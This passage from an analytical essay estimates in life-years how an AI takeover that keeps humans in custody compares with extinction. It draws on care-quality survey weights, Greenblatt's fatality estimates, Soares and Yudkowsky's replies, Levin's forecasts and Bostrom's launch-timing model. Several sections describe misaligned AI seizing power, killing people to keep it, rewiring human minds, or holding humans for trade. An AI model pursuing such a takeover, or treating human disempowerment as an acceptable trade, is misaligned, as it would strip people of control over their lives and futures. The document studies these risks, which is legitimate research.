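The ICECAP questionnaires measure what people are able to do and be, such as having friends or feeling secure. Independence is one of five items in each. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) gives the values for the version for people aged 65 and over. Being completely independent has a value of 0.209 and being unable to be at all independent has a value of −0.051, a difference of 0.26, or 26% of the whole scale. Only love and friendship matter more, at 27%.

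In the version for adults of all ages, independence accounts for about 18% of the scale, while stability and attachment each account for about 22%. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) bases these weights on best-worst choices by 413 people in Britain. Across the five items, people valued escaping the lowest level more than reaching the highest.

These percentages measure something different from the ASCOT losses, so the larger figures don't necessarily mean a greater loss. Zero on an ICECAP scale is a life with no capability, meaning the lowest level on all five items. Dead people have no capabilities either, but a living person at zero may still be better off than if they were dead.

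Converting the 26% requires knowing how a life at the bottom of the scale compares with being dead. If that life had a quality weight of 0.3, the scale would cover 0.7 of a year's value, and losing independence would reduce that value by 0.18. If the weight were −0.2, the scale would cover 1.2, and the reduction would be 0.31.

Flynn and colleagues tried to find this missing number. Their older respondents had said whether each of 16 imaginary lives was at least as good as their own and, if not, whether it was "a life worth living". The standard statistical model treats such choices as partly random, so anyone might occasionally prefer death to a bad life. But some people think life is always worth living, and the model can represent them only by making every life infinitely better than death. When the researchers varied the proportion of such people, the estimated value of the worst lives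 moved from better than death to worse than death. Only 26% of respondents clearly fitted the model's assumptions. The researchers concluded that placing death on the scale requires asking people to choose between lives of different lengths, as time trade-off does.

*What's important when caring for a loved one?* is an Austrian study of people who care for a relative or friend. The three conditions they least wanted were, starting with the worst, having no time or space to be oneself, doing nothing one values, and having no control over daily life. The scores run from 0 to 1 without reference to death, so they cannot be multiplied by life-years either. As in England, scores did not differ significantly between having as much as one wanted and having enough, but they fell steeply once people had less than enough.

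Independence is also different from control. A person who needs help to dress can still decide what to wear and when to get up, while a healthy prisoner who dresses without help may have no say in either. Custody could leave people completely independent physically while taking away nearly all their control, so the ASCOT wording fits it better.

### People who already depend on others

Most of these weights come from people who imagined losing control. Netten and colleagues also interviewed 458 people who used equipment services, mostly because of physical impairments. Of these, 38% had less control over their daily lives than they needed, or none, compared with 10% of the general public.

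Under the English weights, service users average about 0.73 and the public about 0.89, assuming that people who receive no help have lost no dignity. Differences in control explain only about 0.03 of that gap. The rest comes from areas such as safety, social contact and how people spend their time. Many people who depend on others therefore have lives far above zero on this scale. But few of these service users were in anything like custody. Only 6% said they had no control at all, and all of them were well enough to complete a demanding interview.

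The service users' best-worst choices were much like those of the public, so both groups rank control similarly against food, safety and company. That counts against the idea that healthy people fear losing control only because they have never experienced it. But only members of the public made the time trade-offs, so the results don't show whether service users would give up as many years of life to get control back.

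Among service users, those who had adequate control valued it more than those who lacked it. People who lose control may come to care less about it, as the captives in the earlier example might, or people who care more about control may work harder to keep it. The survey interviewed each person only once, so it can't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, the weights people give when they imagine losing control would overstate how bad people in custody would feel after some years.

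Researchers can estimate the value of different living conditions from how people in those conditions say their lives are going, rather than asking others to imagine an unfamiliar life. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2020) used this approach to value the ICECAP conditions. However, people's reports may reflect lowered hopes.

### What the weights imply for everyone alive

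The table applies the three weights that set being dead at zero to the 372 billion life-years that people alive in 2026 have left. In its scenario, an AI spares everyone, takes away all their control over daily life and changes nothing else.

| Source of the weight | Cost of having no control | Quality weight | Custody-extinction gap (billions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-HWB-S, UK | 0.082 | 0.918 | 341 |
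| ASCOT, England | 0.203 | 0.797 | 296 |
| ASCOT, Japan | 0.221 | 0.779 | 290 |

On these figures, a total loss of everyday control would destroy between 31 and 82 billion life-years of value. The objective-list theorist in the earlier example deducted 0.3 for control over one's own life, which is more than any of these surveys found. The theorist could still be right, since people can underestimate how good something is for them, but needs an argument for the extra deduction.

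An ASCOT weight of 1 means an ideal life, but a quality weight of 1 means an ordinary free year, so the ASCOT figures need a small correction. The English public averages about 0.89 on ASCOT. Removing the control they have would lower that to about 0.71, which is 79% of the ordinary level. With this correction, the gap would be 294 billion life-years instead of 296 billion.

Milder custody would do less harm. If everyone went from having as much control as they wanted to having adequate control, the loss would be about 6 billion life-years, using the English weights. An AI that ruled the world but let people run their own daily lives might cause a loss of about this size, not counting whatever collective control is worth to them.

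These are rough illustrations, because the people surveyed don't represent humanity well. All three weights come from adults in two rich countries, but most people live elsewhere, and people under 25 have 57% of the life-years at stake. Respondents in England and Japan rated having no control similarly but differed sharply on having too little, so there is no reason to expect the rest of the world to match either country.

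### When other losses come with it

An AI that took away people's control would probably change other parts of their lives too. Netten and colleagues describe someone who has some control but not enough, is socially isolated and feels less than adequately safe. The way others help this person sometimes undermines their self-respect, but they have good food, an adequate home and enough worthwhile things to do. The weight for this life is 0.5, the same as the objective-list theorist's invented figure for the managed institution. If the person had no control at all, the weight would fall to 0.39.

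The next table starts with an ideal life and moves one area after another to its worst level, using the English weights. Each row includes all the losses above it.

| Loss added | Quality weight | Gap (billions of life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| No control over daily life | 0.80 | 296 |
| Nothing worthwhile to do | 0.63 | 236 |
| Treatment that destroys self-respect | 0.52 | 192 |
| Social isolation | 0.39 | 144 |
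| No feeling of safety | 0.23 | 86 |
| Too little food, with a risk to health | 0.09 | 34 |
| No personal cleanliness | −0.05 | −20 |
| A dirty, uncomfortable home | −0.17 | −63 |

With the English weights, custody becomes worse than extinction only at the seventh step. Reordering the losses would not make this happen sooner, because no six of them together bring the weight to zero. With the Japanese weights, some combinations of six do. In England, a well-fed captive in a clean room who is idle, humiliated, lonely and afraid would have a weight of 0.23, but more than three-quarters of the gap between custody and extinction would be gone.

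It takes fewer problems to bring a weight below zero when one of them is very severe pain. On the EQ-HWB-S, someone with very severe pain and no control who cannot get around, cannot do everyday activities and is depressed most of the time has a weight of −0.03. Without the pain, the weight would be 0.34. A captive with no pain but all eight of the other problems at their worst would be just below zero, at −0.01. An AI could therefore do a great deal to keep captives' lives worth living by treating pain, including pain they already have.

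Simple addition may mislead in extreme cases. A person with no control might bear isolation more easily if she could at least choose how to fill her time, or she might suffer more because she could do nothing about being isolated. If she suffered more, the weight would fall below zero sooner than the table implies.

### How AI custody would differ

People whose lives are controlled by others often suffer other harms too. Prisoners may face violence, live in poverty and carry a stigma after release. People in care homes may be ill or grieving. An AI might cause none of these harms, and it could give its captives better food and medicine than they have now. If so, treating all of a prisoner's misery as the effect of losing control would make AI custody look worse than it would be.

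Other differences could make AI custody worse than the surveys suggest. Respondents imagined ten years without control, but the average person alive has 45 years left. Some people might adapt over that time, but others might find each decade harder to bear. A care user may also hope to recover, move to another home or complain to someone with power over the staff. In AI custody, nobody would have power over the AI, and the hope of getting out might disappear within a few years.

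Custody would also apply to everyone. A prisoner is confined while other people are free, which can be humiliating and can leave a family outside without a parent. If the AI held everyone under the same rules, people would have no free neighbours to envy and might keep their families around them, but they would also have no free relatives to visit them, campaign for them or bring news of ordinary life. The surveys cannot show which effect would be larger, because respondents imagined losing control in a society that otherwise carried on as before.

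These questionnaires don't measure collective self-government, so the 0.1 that the objective-list theorist deducted for it would be added to the measured loss.

Losing control might damage people's health and shorten their lives. The weights also leave out this effect, because the imagined life in a time trade-off always lasts ten years.

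## If custody spares only some people, or changes how long they live

After a takeover, the AI would control how many people survive and how long each survivor lives. If it spares 65% of people, the gap between custody and extinction falls from 372 billion life-years to about 242 billion. If it spares everyone but they all die after 20 years, the gap is about 154 billion. If it stops people from ageing, the gap could exceed 11 trillion.

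### How many people would survive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would end in extinction about 25% of the time, and that in the other 75% of cases about 35% of people would die on average. Together, these guesses imply that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people now alive. Greenblatt calls the essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

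The share spared in the formula is therefore 65%. Using the overall figure of 50% would count extinction twice, because the formula already compares custody with extinction. Sparing 65% of people leaves 242 billion life-years before any quality weight, or 193 billion after applying the English weight of about 0.8 for having no control over daily life.

The calculation assumes that people of all ages are equally likely to die. If the AI spared the youngest 65%, they would have about 305 billion life-years left. The oldest 65% would have about 180 billion, fewer than a random half of all people would have.

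### Why people might die

Killing people might help an AI seize power or keep it. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would have more reason to do this, since humans could still threaten it. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that one of them stood to gain from releasing a pandemic. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. Leaving aside cases where industrial expansion wipes everyone out, Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

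Some readers thought this too low. Greenblatt relied partly on the fact that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Critics answered that coup leaders want people to rule over, and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few citizens either. He also replied that an AI could often gain power gradually, in which case mass killing would only provoke a stronger response. The second reply is better because it applies even to an AI that has no use for people.

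Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in the estimate. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that it kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to death. Humans feature heavily in AI training, which could leave an AI with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance at 8% for many deaths and 4% for extinction.

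### The cost of keeping people alive

The argument for survival is that sheltering people would take almost none of the AI's time or resources. It could expand at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then continue. Greenblatt thinks that leaving the Earth intact and expanding in space would delay the AI longer, though probably by less than a year, and would still use only about a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

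An AI that did not care about humans might still spare them as part of a trade, for instance for a reward from aliens it met later who wanted humans alive. Greenblatt also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. About 60% of Greenblatt's confidence that AIs would have some motive to spare people comes from trade, and 40% comes from the AI's own concern for them.

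Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that at least a small motive exists, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. It might not be enough if the AI is so impatient that even a month's delay would be a serious loss, if several AIs are racing and none could stop without falling behind, or if the AI never gets around to such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive protects people from the expansion. Stronger motives, and the possibility that the AI does not want to expand quickly, raise this to about 75%.

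The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One commenter, who accepted the basic argument, put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that a small motive protects people falls from about 70% to 12%. A small motive would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when sparing people could make the AI's attempt fail.

Greenblatt also answered the objection that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may be a whole galaxy. An AI that merely prefers a world with humans to one without them would sacrifice them for a galaxy. But some kinds of concern make an agent willing to give up a small fraction of its resources, however large they are. Greenblatt gives the example that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Critics objected that this generalises from one example, since humans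 evolved and AIs did not. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to spare people.

In a later comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt was somewhat less optimistic, and raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, to about 35%. Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people to protect them, and a 75% chance that trade would give it sufficient reason to do so, provided that it cares about such trade and nobody offers more for something else.

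### Soares's reply

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Greenblatt that a rogue superintelligence would leave humans with something like the life of zoo animals at best. He had earlier compared humans to horses in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that valued humans in this way would spare them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

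Soares replies to Greenblatt that an AI's weak concern for humans would probably become distorted, and that existing people would probably not be what satisfied it best. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that this is likely because an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too.

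Even if an AI wanted "free people getting what they want", things could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might move everyone's minds into a computer and leave them alone, until the first people to master their new environment made themselves permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and think an AI would probably never begin to act in these ways.

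Much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about whether people would flourish. But custody could be far better than extinction even if they didn't, because a dull or heavily managed life can still be much better than death. An AI could therefore fall short of the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares describe and still leave most of the 372 billion life-years worth having. Their point about editing is a stronger objection, because it suggests that an AI might keep humans but not the particular people alive now.

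### When a changed mind counts as a death

Greenblatt's definition of death includes changes that turn someone into an extremely different person, and any change made without informed consent that the person would consider as bad as dying. Uploading, in which the AI scans a brain and runs a copy on a computer, counts as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it after reflection. Pausing a copy and never restarting it also counts as death.

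Suppose an AI leaves all 8.3 billion people's bodies alive but rewires every brain to approve of its rule. This would look like custody from the outside, but Greenblatt would call it extinction, which makes the share spared and the gap both 0. Someone who thinks the rewired people are still the same people would instead set the share spared at 1 and adjust the quality weight, as the hedonist and the objective-list theorist did for altered minds.

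The definition of death probably makes little difference to Greenblatt's estimate. Deliberate alteration falls under the cause of death with the lowest probability, and Greenblatt says that counting uploads without consent as death makes no big difference either. The definition matters far more if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because they expect an AI that cares a little about people to alter them. Two people could then agree on what the AI would do and still disagree about whether it had killed everyone.

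### Estimates from 2026

Paul Christiano returned to the subject in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying it is "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or shortly afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. His statement broadly agrees with Greenblatt's estimate, but he gives no number for the share of people spared.

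In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of online notes, Levin expects much heavier losses, estimating that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. Levin thinks an AI takeover would rarely kill around half of humanity. In airliner accidents, usually nobody dies, but when somebody does, about half the time everyone on board is killed, because few combinations of speed and angle kill only some of the passengers. Similarly, Levin thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and aims would kill only half of humanity.

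Levin also argues that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Their defences would hold until hospitals, armies and power grids failed, and then deaths would rise suddenly. This argument is a serious problem for the scenario in which billions die as a side effect of industry while the rest live on in shelters. It is less of a problem if the AI is already too powerful for resistance to threaten it, though Levin thinks this would require disarming humanity almost instantly.

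The 89% comes from a forecast that includes futures without a takeover:

| What superintelligence does | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone, or keeps a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

The figure matches a calculation that counts only the top two rows as takeovers and assumes that half of people die in the middle row: (29 + 4) / 37. Under that calculation, no takeover spares nearly everyone. If some of the 63% were bloodless takeovers, the average death toll would be lower. For example, counting ten percentage points of the 63% as takeovers would lower it to about 70%.

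Levin puts extinction and a tiny zoo in the same group, and for a presentist they are almost the same. If the AI kept 10,000 people for 45 years each, custody would be worth 450,000 life-years, about a millionth of the full 372 billion. Someone with an impersonal view might care far more about the difference, because those 10,000 people could have descendants.

Greenblatt and Levin agree that moderate disagreements about these numbers should not change what most people do. But for someone who counts only people alive now, the numbers greatly affect how bad a takeover is. People alive now keep 186 billion life-years if half of them survive and 41 billion if 11% do.

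### If everyone dies after 20 years

An AI might keep people alive at first and then stop. It might want human workers only until it had enough robots, or another AI might take over from it. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an online essay from 2025, argues that most biological humans could die 10 to 80 years after even a fairly gentle transition to superintelligence. In its scenario, Earth starts out as a protected zone. But AIs can copy and modify themselves, and the ones that seize the most resources multiply fastest. Once they have used up the rest of the solar system, they turn to the resources humans hold.

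The scenario depends on many AIs competing with no authority above them. A single AI that held all power could prevent it, and according to the essay, so might a group of AIs that agreed early enough. So the danger is greatest when rival AIs share custody of humans.

If everyone alive in 2026 lived exactly 20 more years, they would live 166 billion more years in total. But some would die sooner from ordinary causes. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, which Bostrom cites, those deaths would remove about 12 billion life-years, leaving 154 billion. That is 41% of the life-years these people would have at 2026 death rates without the 20-year limit. If only 65% of people survived the takeover, 100 billion would be left.

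Young people would lose most. People under 25 have an average of 64 years left, so a 20-year limit would take away more than two-thirds of that time. Most people over 65 would lose little, because few of them expect to live another 20 years.

Greenblatt would count this future as extinction, because the definition covers any takeover that causes every human to die within 300 years. If an AI prevented all births and let everyone now alive die of old age, that would also be extinction, though for a presentist those people would have had their full 372 billion life-years. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come within a few years of a takeover, so slow extinctions probably make up a small part of the 25%. But estimating how much life people would lose requires knowing when they would die, as well as the chance of extinction.

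### Where the figure of 1,400 years comes from

An AI could also make lives much longer. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. The risk normally rises with age. Bostrom supposes that medicine could restore everyone to youthful health and permanently hold their risk of death at about 0.07% a year.

When the risk stays constant, the average time until death is 1 divided by the yearly risk, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives 1,429 years, which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. The result depends heavily on the exact death rate, since 0.05% would give 2,000 years and 0.08% would give 1,250. Lifespans would also vary widely, with half of people dying within about 990 years and 7% within the first century.

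Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. In a more modest case, ageing remains unsolved and the average person has 60 years left.

| What happens to survivors | Average years each | Gap if everyone survives (billions of life-years) | Gap if 65% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All die after 20 years | 18.5 | 154 | 100 |
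| Death rates stay at 2026 levels | 44.8 | 372 | 242 |
| Medicine improves but ageing continues | 60 | 498 | 324 |
| Death rates stay at those of healthy 20-year-olds | 1,400 | 11,620 | 7,553 |

With the longest lifespans, the total number of life-years stays large even after a severe loss of people or quality of life. If the AI killed 90% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years at a quality weight of 0.5, custody would be worth 581 billion life-years, more than if the AI spared everyone and left their lifespans and quality of life unchanged.

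### Why an AI might not provide the medicine

Bostrom's figure applies to a successful launch, after which superintelligence works on medicine for people's benefit. An AI that had taken power against its developers' intentions might not have that aim. If it could shelter billions of people, it would probably have the resources to treat them as well. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a sufficiently powerful AI could, with little effort, secure humanity's survival and as much flourishing as humanity's limited resources allow, if it is at least slightly on humanity's side.

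The AI's reason for keeping humans would matter more. If it kept them as a record of natural human life, it might leave ageing alone, as a nature reserve lets its animals grow old. If it kept them to trade with aliens, it would supply them in whatever form the buyers wanted. One of Greenblatt's critics suggested that some buyers might prefer a pristine stored copy of humanity to people who had spent ages in poor conditions. An AI that regarded humans as a nuisance but didn't want to kill them could wait for them to die.

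Even a small chance that the AI provides the medicine greatly increases the expected gap. If one AI in 20 provided it and the rest left death rates unchanged, the expected gap would be about 934 billion life-years, with nearly two-thirds coming from the one case in 20. Anyone who adds up years without discounting therefore has to estimate how likely this kind of custody is before almost anything else.

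Discounting future years narrows these differences. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years count as about 33. The worldwide totals would be about 117 billion years if everyone dies after 20 years, 190 billion at 2026 death rates and 270 billion with the medicine, so the longest lives would be worth little more than twice the shortest, instead of 75 times as much. Diminishing value has a weaker effect. On the curve Bostrom uses, 1,400 years are worth about 13 times as much as 45, rather than 31 times.

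Longer lives also make bad custody worse. At a weight of −0.1, custody would be 37 billion life-years worse than extinction with ordinary lifespans, and 1.2 trillion worse with 1,400-year lifespans. The AI could prevent most of that harm by letting people refuse the medicine or end their lives. But if it wanted a stable number of humans for its own purposes, it might not let them.

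## How custody compares with keeping control of AI

Custody can be far better than extinction and still deprive people of most of the life they could have had. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. At a quality weight of 0.8, roughly what the English survey implies for a total loss of everyday control, 40 years of custody are worth 32 ordinary years. That is 80% of what people would get if nobody built superintelligence, but only about 2% of the 1,400 years they would get on average if they kept control of a superintelligence and it stopped ageing.

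### What custody replaces

Humans could keep control by never building superintelligence, or by building an aligned one. The table compares custody with each of these futures and with extinction. It assumes that under custody, the AI spares everyone and leaves lifespans unchanged.

| What would happen instead of custody | Ordinary years per person | Gain or loss from custody | Custody as a share |
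|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | +32 | n/a |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | 40 | −8 | 80% |
| Aligned AI improves medicine, but ageing continues | 60 | −28 | 53% |
| Aligned AI stops ageing | 1,400 | −1,368 | 2% |

People would live 32 years longer under custody than if humanity went extinct, however long they would have lived had humans kept control of AI. Someone who expects an aligned AI to stop ageing would expect to lose 1,400 years of life through extinction and 1,368 through custody. They might call both a nearly total loss, but they would still have good reason to prefer custody, since 32 years is most of a working life.

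The 2% figure depends on counting distant years as much as near ones. With a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 23, so custody would be worth more than half as much as the best future in the table.

The figure also assumes everyone would benefit from an aligned AI. Some online critics doubt this because the AI might serve only the people who controlled it. If a tenth of the population got 1,400 years and the rest got the usual 40, the average would be 176 years, and custody would be worth 18% of that.

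Bostrom (2003) had already distinguished between the years of ordinary life that extinction would take from people and the far greater benefits it might deny them. If nobody alive at the time would live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, he argued, a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would consider extinction bad because it would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not more important than everything else.

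But Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance that some people alive today will last that long below 1%. They might then live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, so losing even a small chance of this could matter more than losing the 40 years. Bostrom was unsure how much such a future would be worth to them, since great wealth today does not seem to make people much better off. Custody would save most of the ordinary years, but people would lose the chance of the far longer future unless the AI was generous.

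### Launching now or never

Someone who counts only existing people therefore has reason to hurry as well as to be careful, because those people can benefit from superintelligence only if it arrives before they die. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die anyway.

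The simplest model in the paper offers two options. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If somebody launches it immediately, either everyone dies at once or everyone gets 1,400 years. Launching raises average remaining life if

**(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40**

At a 50% risk, launching gives an average of 700 years. At 97% the average is 42 years, still above 40, and at 98% it is 28, so the cut-off is just above 97%.

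The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years gives an expected 40 years. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, the cut-offs would be about 99% for 1,400 years and 67% for 60.

### Adding custody to the choice

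In this model, failure means that everyone dies. Custody adds another possible result, as if the patient could also survive the operation but never leave the hospital. The condition for launching then becomes

**(1 − risk) × years after success + risk × years after failure > years without superintelligence**

Here "risk" means the chance that the AI is misaligned and takes over, whether or not it kills everyone. Suppose half of all people survive a takeover, as the guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imply on average, and live 40 more years at a weight of 0.8. A takeover is then worth 0.5 × 40 × 0.8 = 16 weighted years per person.

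| What happens if the AI is misaligned | Years per person after failure | Cut-off if success gives 1,400 years | Cut-off if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 97% | 33% |
| Half survive at a weight of 0.8 | 16 | 98% | 45% |
| Everyone survives at a weight of 0.8 | 32 | 99% | 71% |
| Everyone survives at a weight of −0.5 | −20 | 96% | 25% |

Custody for half the population raises the cut-off by about one percentage point if success gives 1,400 years, and by 12 points if it gives 60. In both cases, custody reduces what the average person loses in a failed launch from 40 years to 24. Because the loss is two-fifths smaller, people can accept odds of failure that are two-thirds higher.

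With 1,400-year lives, success gains 1,360 years and failure without custody loses 40, so launching breaks even at odds of 34:1 against success. Custody raises the break-even odds to about 57:1, but this raises the break-even chance of failure only from about 97% to 98%. With 60-year lives, success gains only 20 years, and custody raises the break-even odds from 1:2 to 5:6, which raises the break-even chance of failure from about 33% to 45%.

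Whether custody matters to the decision depends on how much people expect to gain from success. In this model, someone who expects 1,400 years of life would take almost any risk, whether failure means death or a long confinement. For someone who expects modest medical progress, the chance of surviving a failure could determine whether the risk is worth taking.

### Whether any risk could be tolerable

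Bostrom points out that the 97% refers to the risk of extinction. The highest tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence could be even greater, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. He adds in a footnote that the risk in the model can also represent the expected fraction of people who die. If misaligned AIs killed half of humanity on average, even certain misalignment would mean a 50% death rate, far below the 97% cut-off.

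That shortcut gives the survivors of a takeover the same 1,400 good years as people living with an aligned AI. If custody leaves lifespans unchanged, the cut-off is 98% rather than 100%. Launching a certainly misaligned AI is better than never launching only if failure is worth more than 40 years per person. If half the population survives and their years are weighted at 0.8, each survivor would need more than 100 years to pass that threshold.

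If the AI stopped ageing for the survivors, failure would be worth 560 years per person. Even if only one misaligned AI in 20 did this and the rest left lifespans unchanged, the average would be about 43 years, just enough to bring the cut-off to 100%. The claim therefore depends on whether an AI that had taken power against its makers' wishes would provide anti-ageing medicine.

Long lives could also lower the cut-off if they were worse than death. One online critic complained that Bostrom leaves out such failures, for example inescapable servitude. If a misaligned AI kept everyone alive for 1,400 years, with each year weighted at −0.5, failure would be worth −700 years per person and the cut-off would fall to 65%. Nobody knows whether custody with very long lives is more likely to be generous or cruel.

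### Killing most people to benefit a few

Another critic used the footnote against the model. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%. The average is 42 years per person, so by the model's standard the deal is better than leaving everyone alone. Most people would find it monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% risk of extinction is worse still, because the 3% who survive the deal could have descendants.

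Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how years are distributed and whether extra years are worth less to people who already have many. He also argued that actively killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. And a lottery that killed 97% of people would give everyone an equal chance but very unequal results, which some egalitarians would object to.

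The diminishing value of extra years rules out the critic's deal. On the curve Bostrom uses, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, not 35 times. Three survivors in 100 are then too few to justify the deal, and the cut-off in the simple model falls from 97% to 93%, which is still very high. The critic also pointed out that in Bostrom's model with safety progress, launching can be best while the risk is still large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its value each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%.

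Custody makes the objection harder to dismiss, because a takeover could make the imaginary deal real. Suppose an AI killed 96% of people and kept the other 4% alive for 1,400 years, with each year given a weight of 0.8. Adding up the weighted years gives an average of about 45 per person, more than the 40 years people would have without superintelligence. A presentist can reject that ranking by using Bostrom's curve, on which this custody is worth less than half of the ordinary future, or by giving priority to those who die early. Adding up years works tolerably well when survivors live about as long as people do now, but it gives very implausible results when a few people live for centuries.

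### What people want for their children and the world

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people do not value their futures the way the model assumes. Haggstrom expects that few people would answer 95%, 20% or even 1% if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. People would be more likely to think the question absurd. It would be paternalistic to insist that they are confused and would really want an early launch.

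Bostrom considers people's concern for others. An old woman might want superintelligence soon for her own sake but prefer to wait for the sake of her grandson, who has decades left. Her grandson might be willing to wait if he thought only of himself, but prefer an early launch because it could save her. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Haggstrom answered that the cancelling works only for people alive today. Many people also care about future generations, who cannot have wishes about us that would balance ours. An online critic similarly said that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better, and that most people already live among devices and institutions they do not understand. He agreed that the wish for the world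 not to end needs a separate analysis.

A person-affecting view can include such wishes if it counts what existing people want as well as how long they live. One commenter suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people in Bostrom's basic timing model live longest on average by waiting about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. People willing to give up a tenth of that average lifespan could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

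Someone who wants humans to govern themselves would be disappointed by both custody and extinction, so counting that wish makes keeping control of AI more valuable but barely changes the gap between custody and extinction. A parent who mainly wants her daughter to grow up gets most of what she wants in custody and nothing in extinction, so counting her wish widens that gap.

### Who should decide

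Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. Patients agree to risky surgery, but an AI company would be putting everyone at risk, including people who had not agreed. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

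Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that one can work out the risks and benefits of an operation without deciding who should make the choice. A patient who makes the final decision may still want to know the odds. He also expected the real decision to come from a process that was neither ideal nor fully legitimate, which left open how people should try to influence it.

The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Haggstrom calls the decision to set future generations aside a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions, and argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to study first. Bostrom said online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a better, more complex view, so its implications were worth knowing.

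That is a reasonable defence of the calculation. It is a weaker defence of the paper's tone, because the conclusion offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson. This means that developers should move quickly towards the ability to build superintelligence, then be ready to slow down before releasing it.

### Whether delay harms people alive now

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for developing AI quickly, largely because of what it could do for the billions of people alive today. Barnett expects faster medical progress and much greater prosperity, and thinks people can reliably predict only these near-term effects.

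Barnett thinks a one-year delay would be clearly worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay to lower it by one point would not be, because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in the meantime. At the current rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million, which is still far more than the 83 million expected deaths that one percentage point of extinction risk represents.

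This comparison treats every death during the delay as one that AI would have prevented. A reader replied that new drugs take many years to reach patients, whoever discovers them, so sufficiently capable AI built in 2030 might have little effect on treatment until the early 2040s. Another reader questioned Barnett's claim that technology powerful enough to destroy humanity could "just as easily" cure ageing. A cure requires an AI to aim at something specific, while many large-scale goals could destroy humanity as a side effect.

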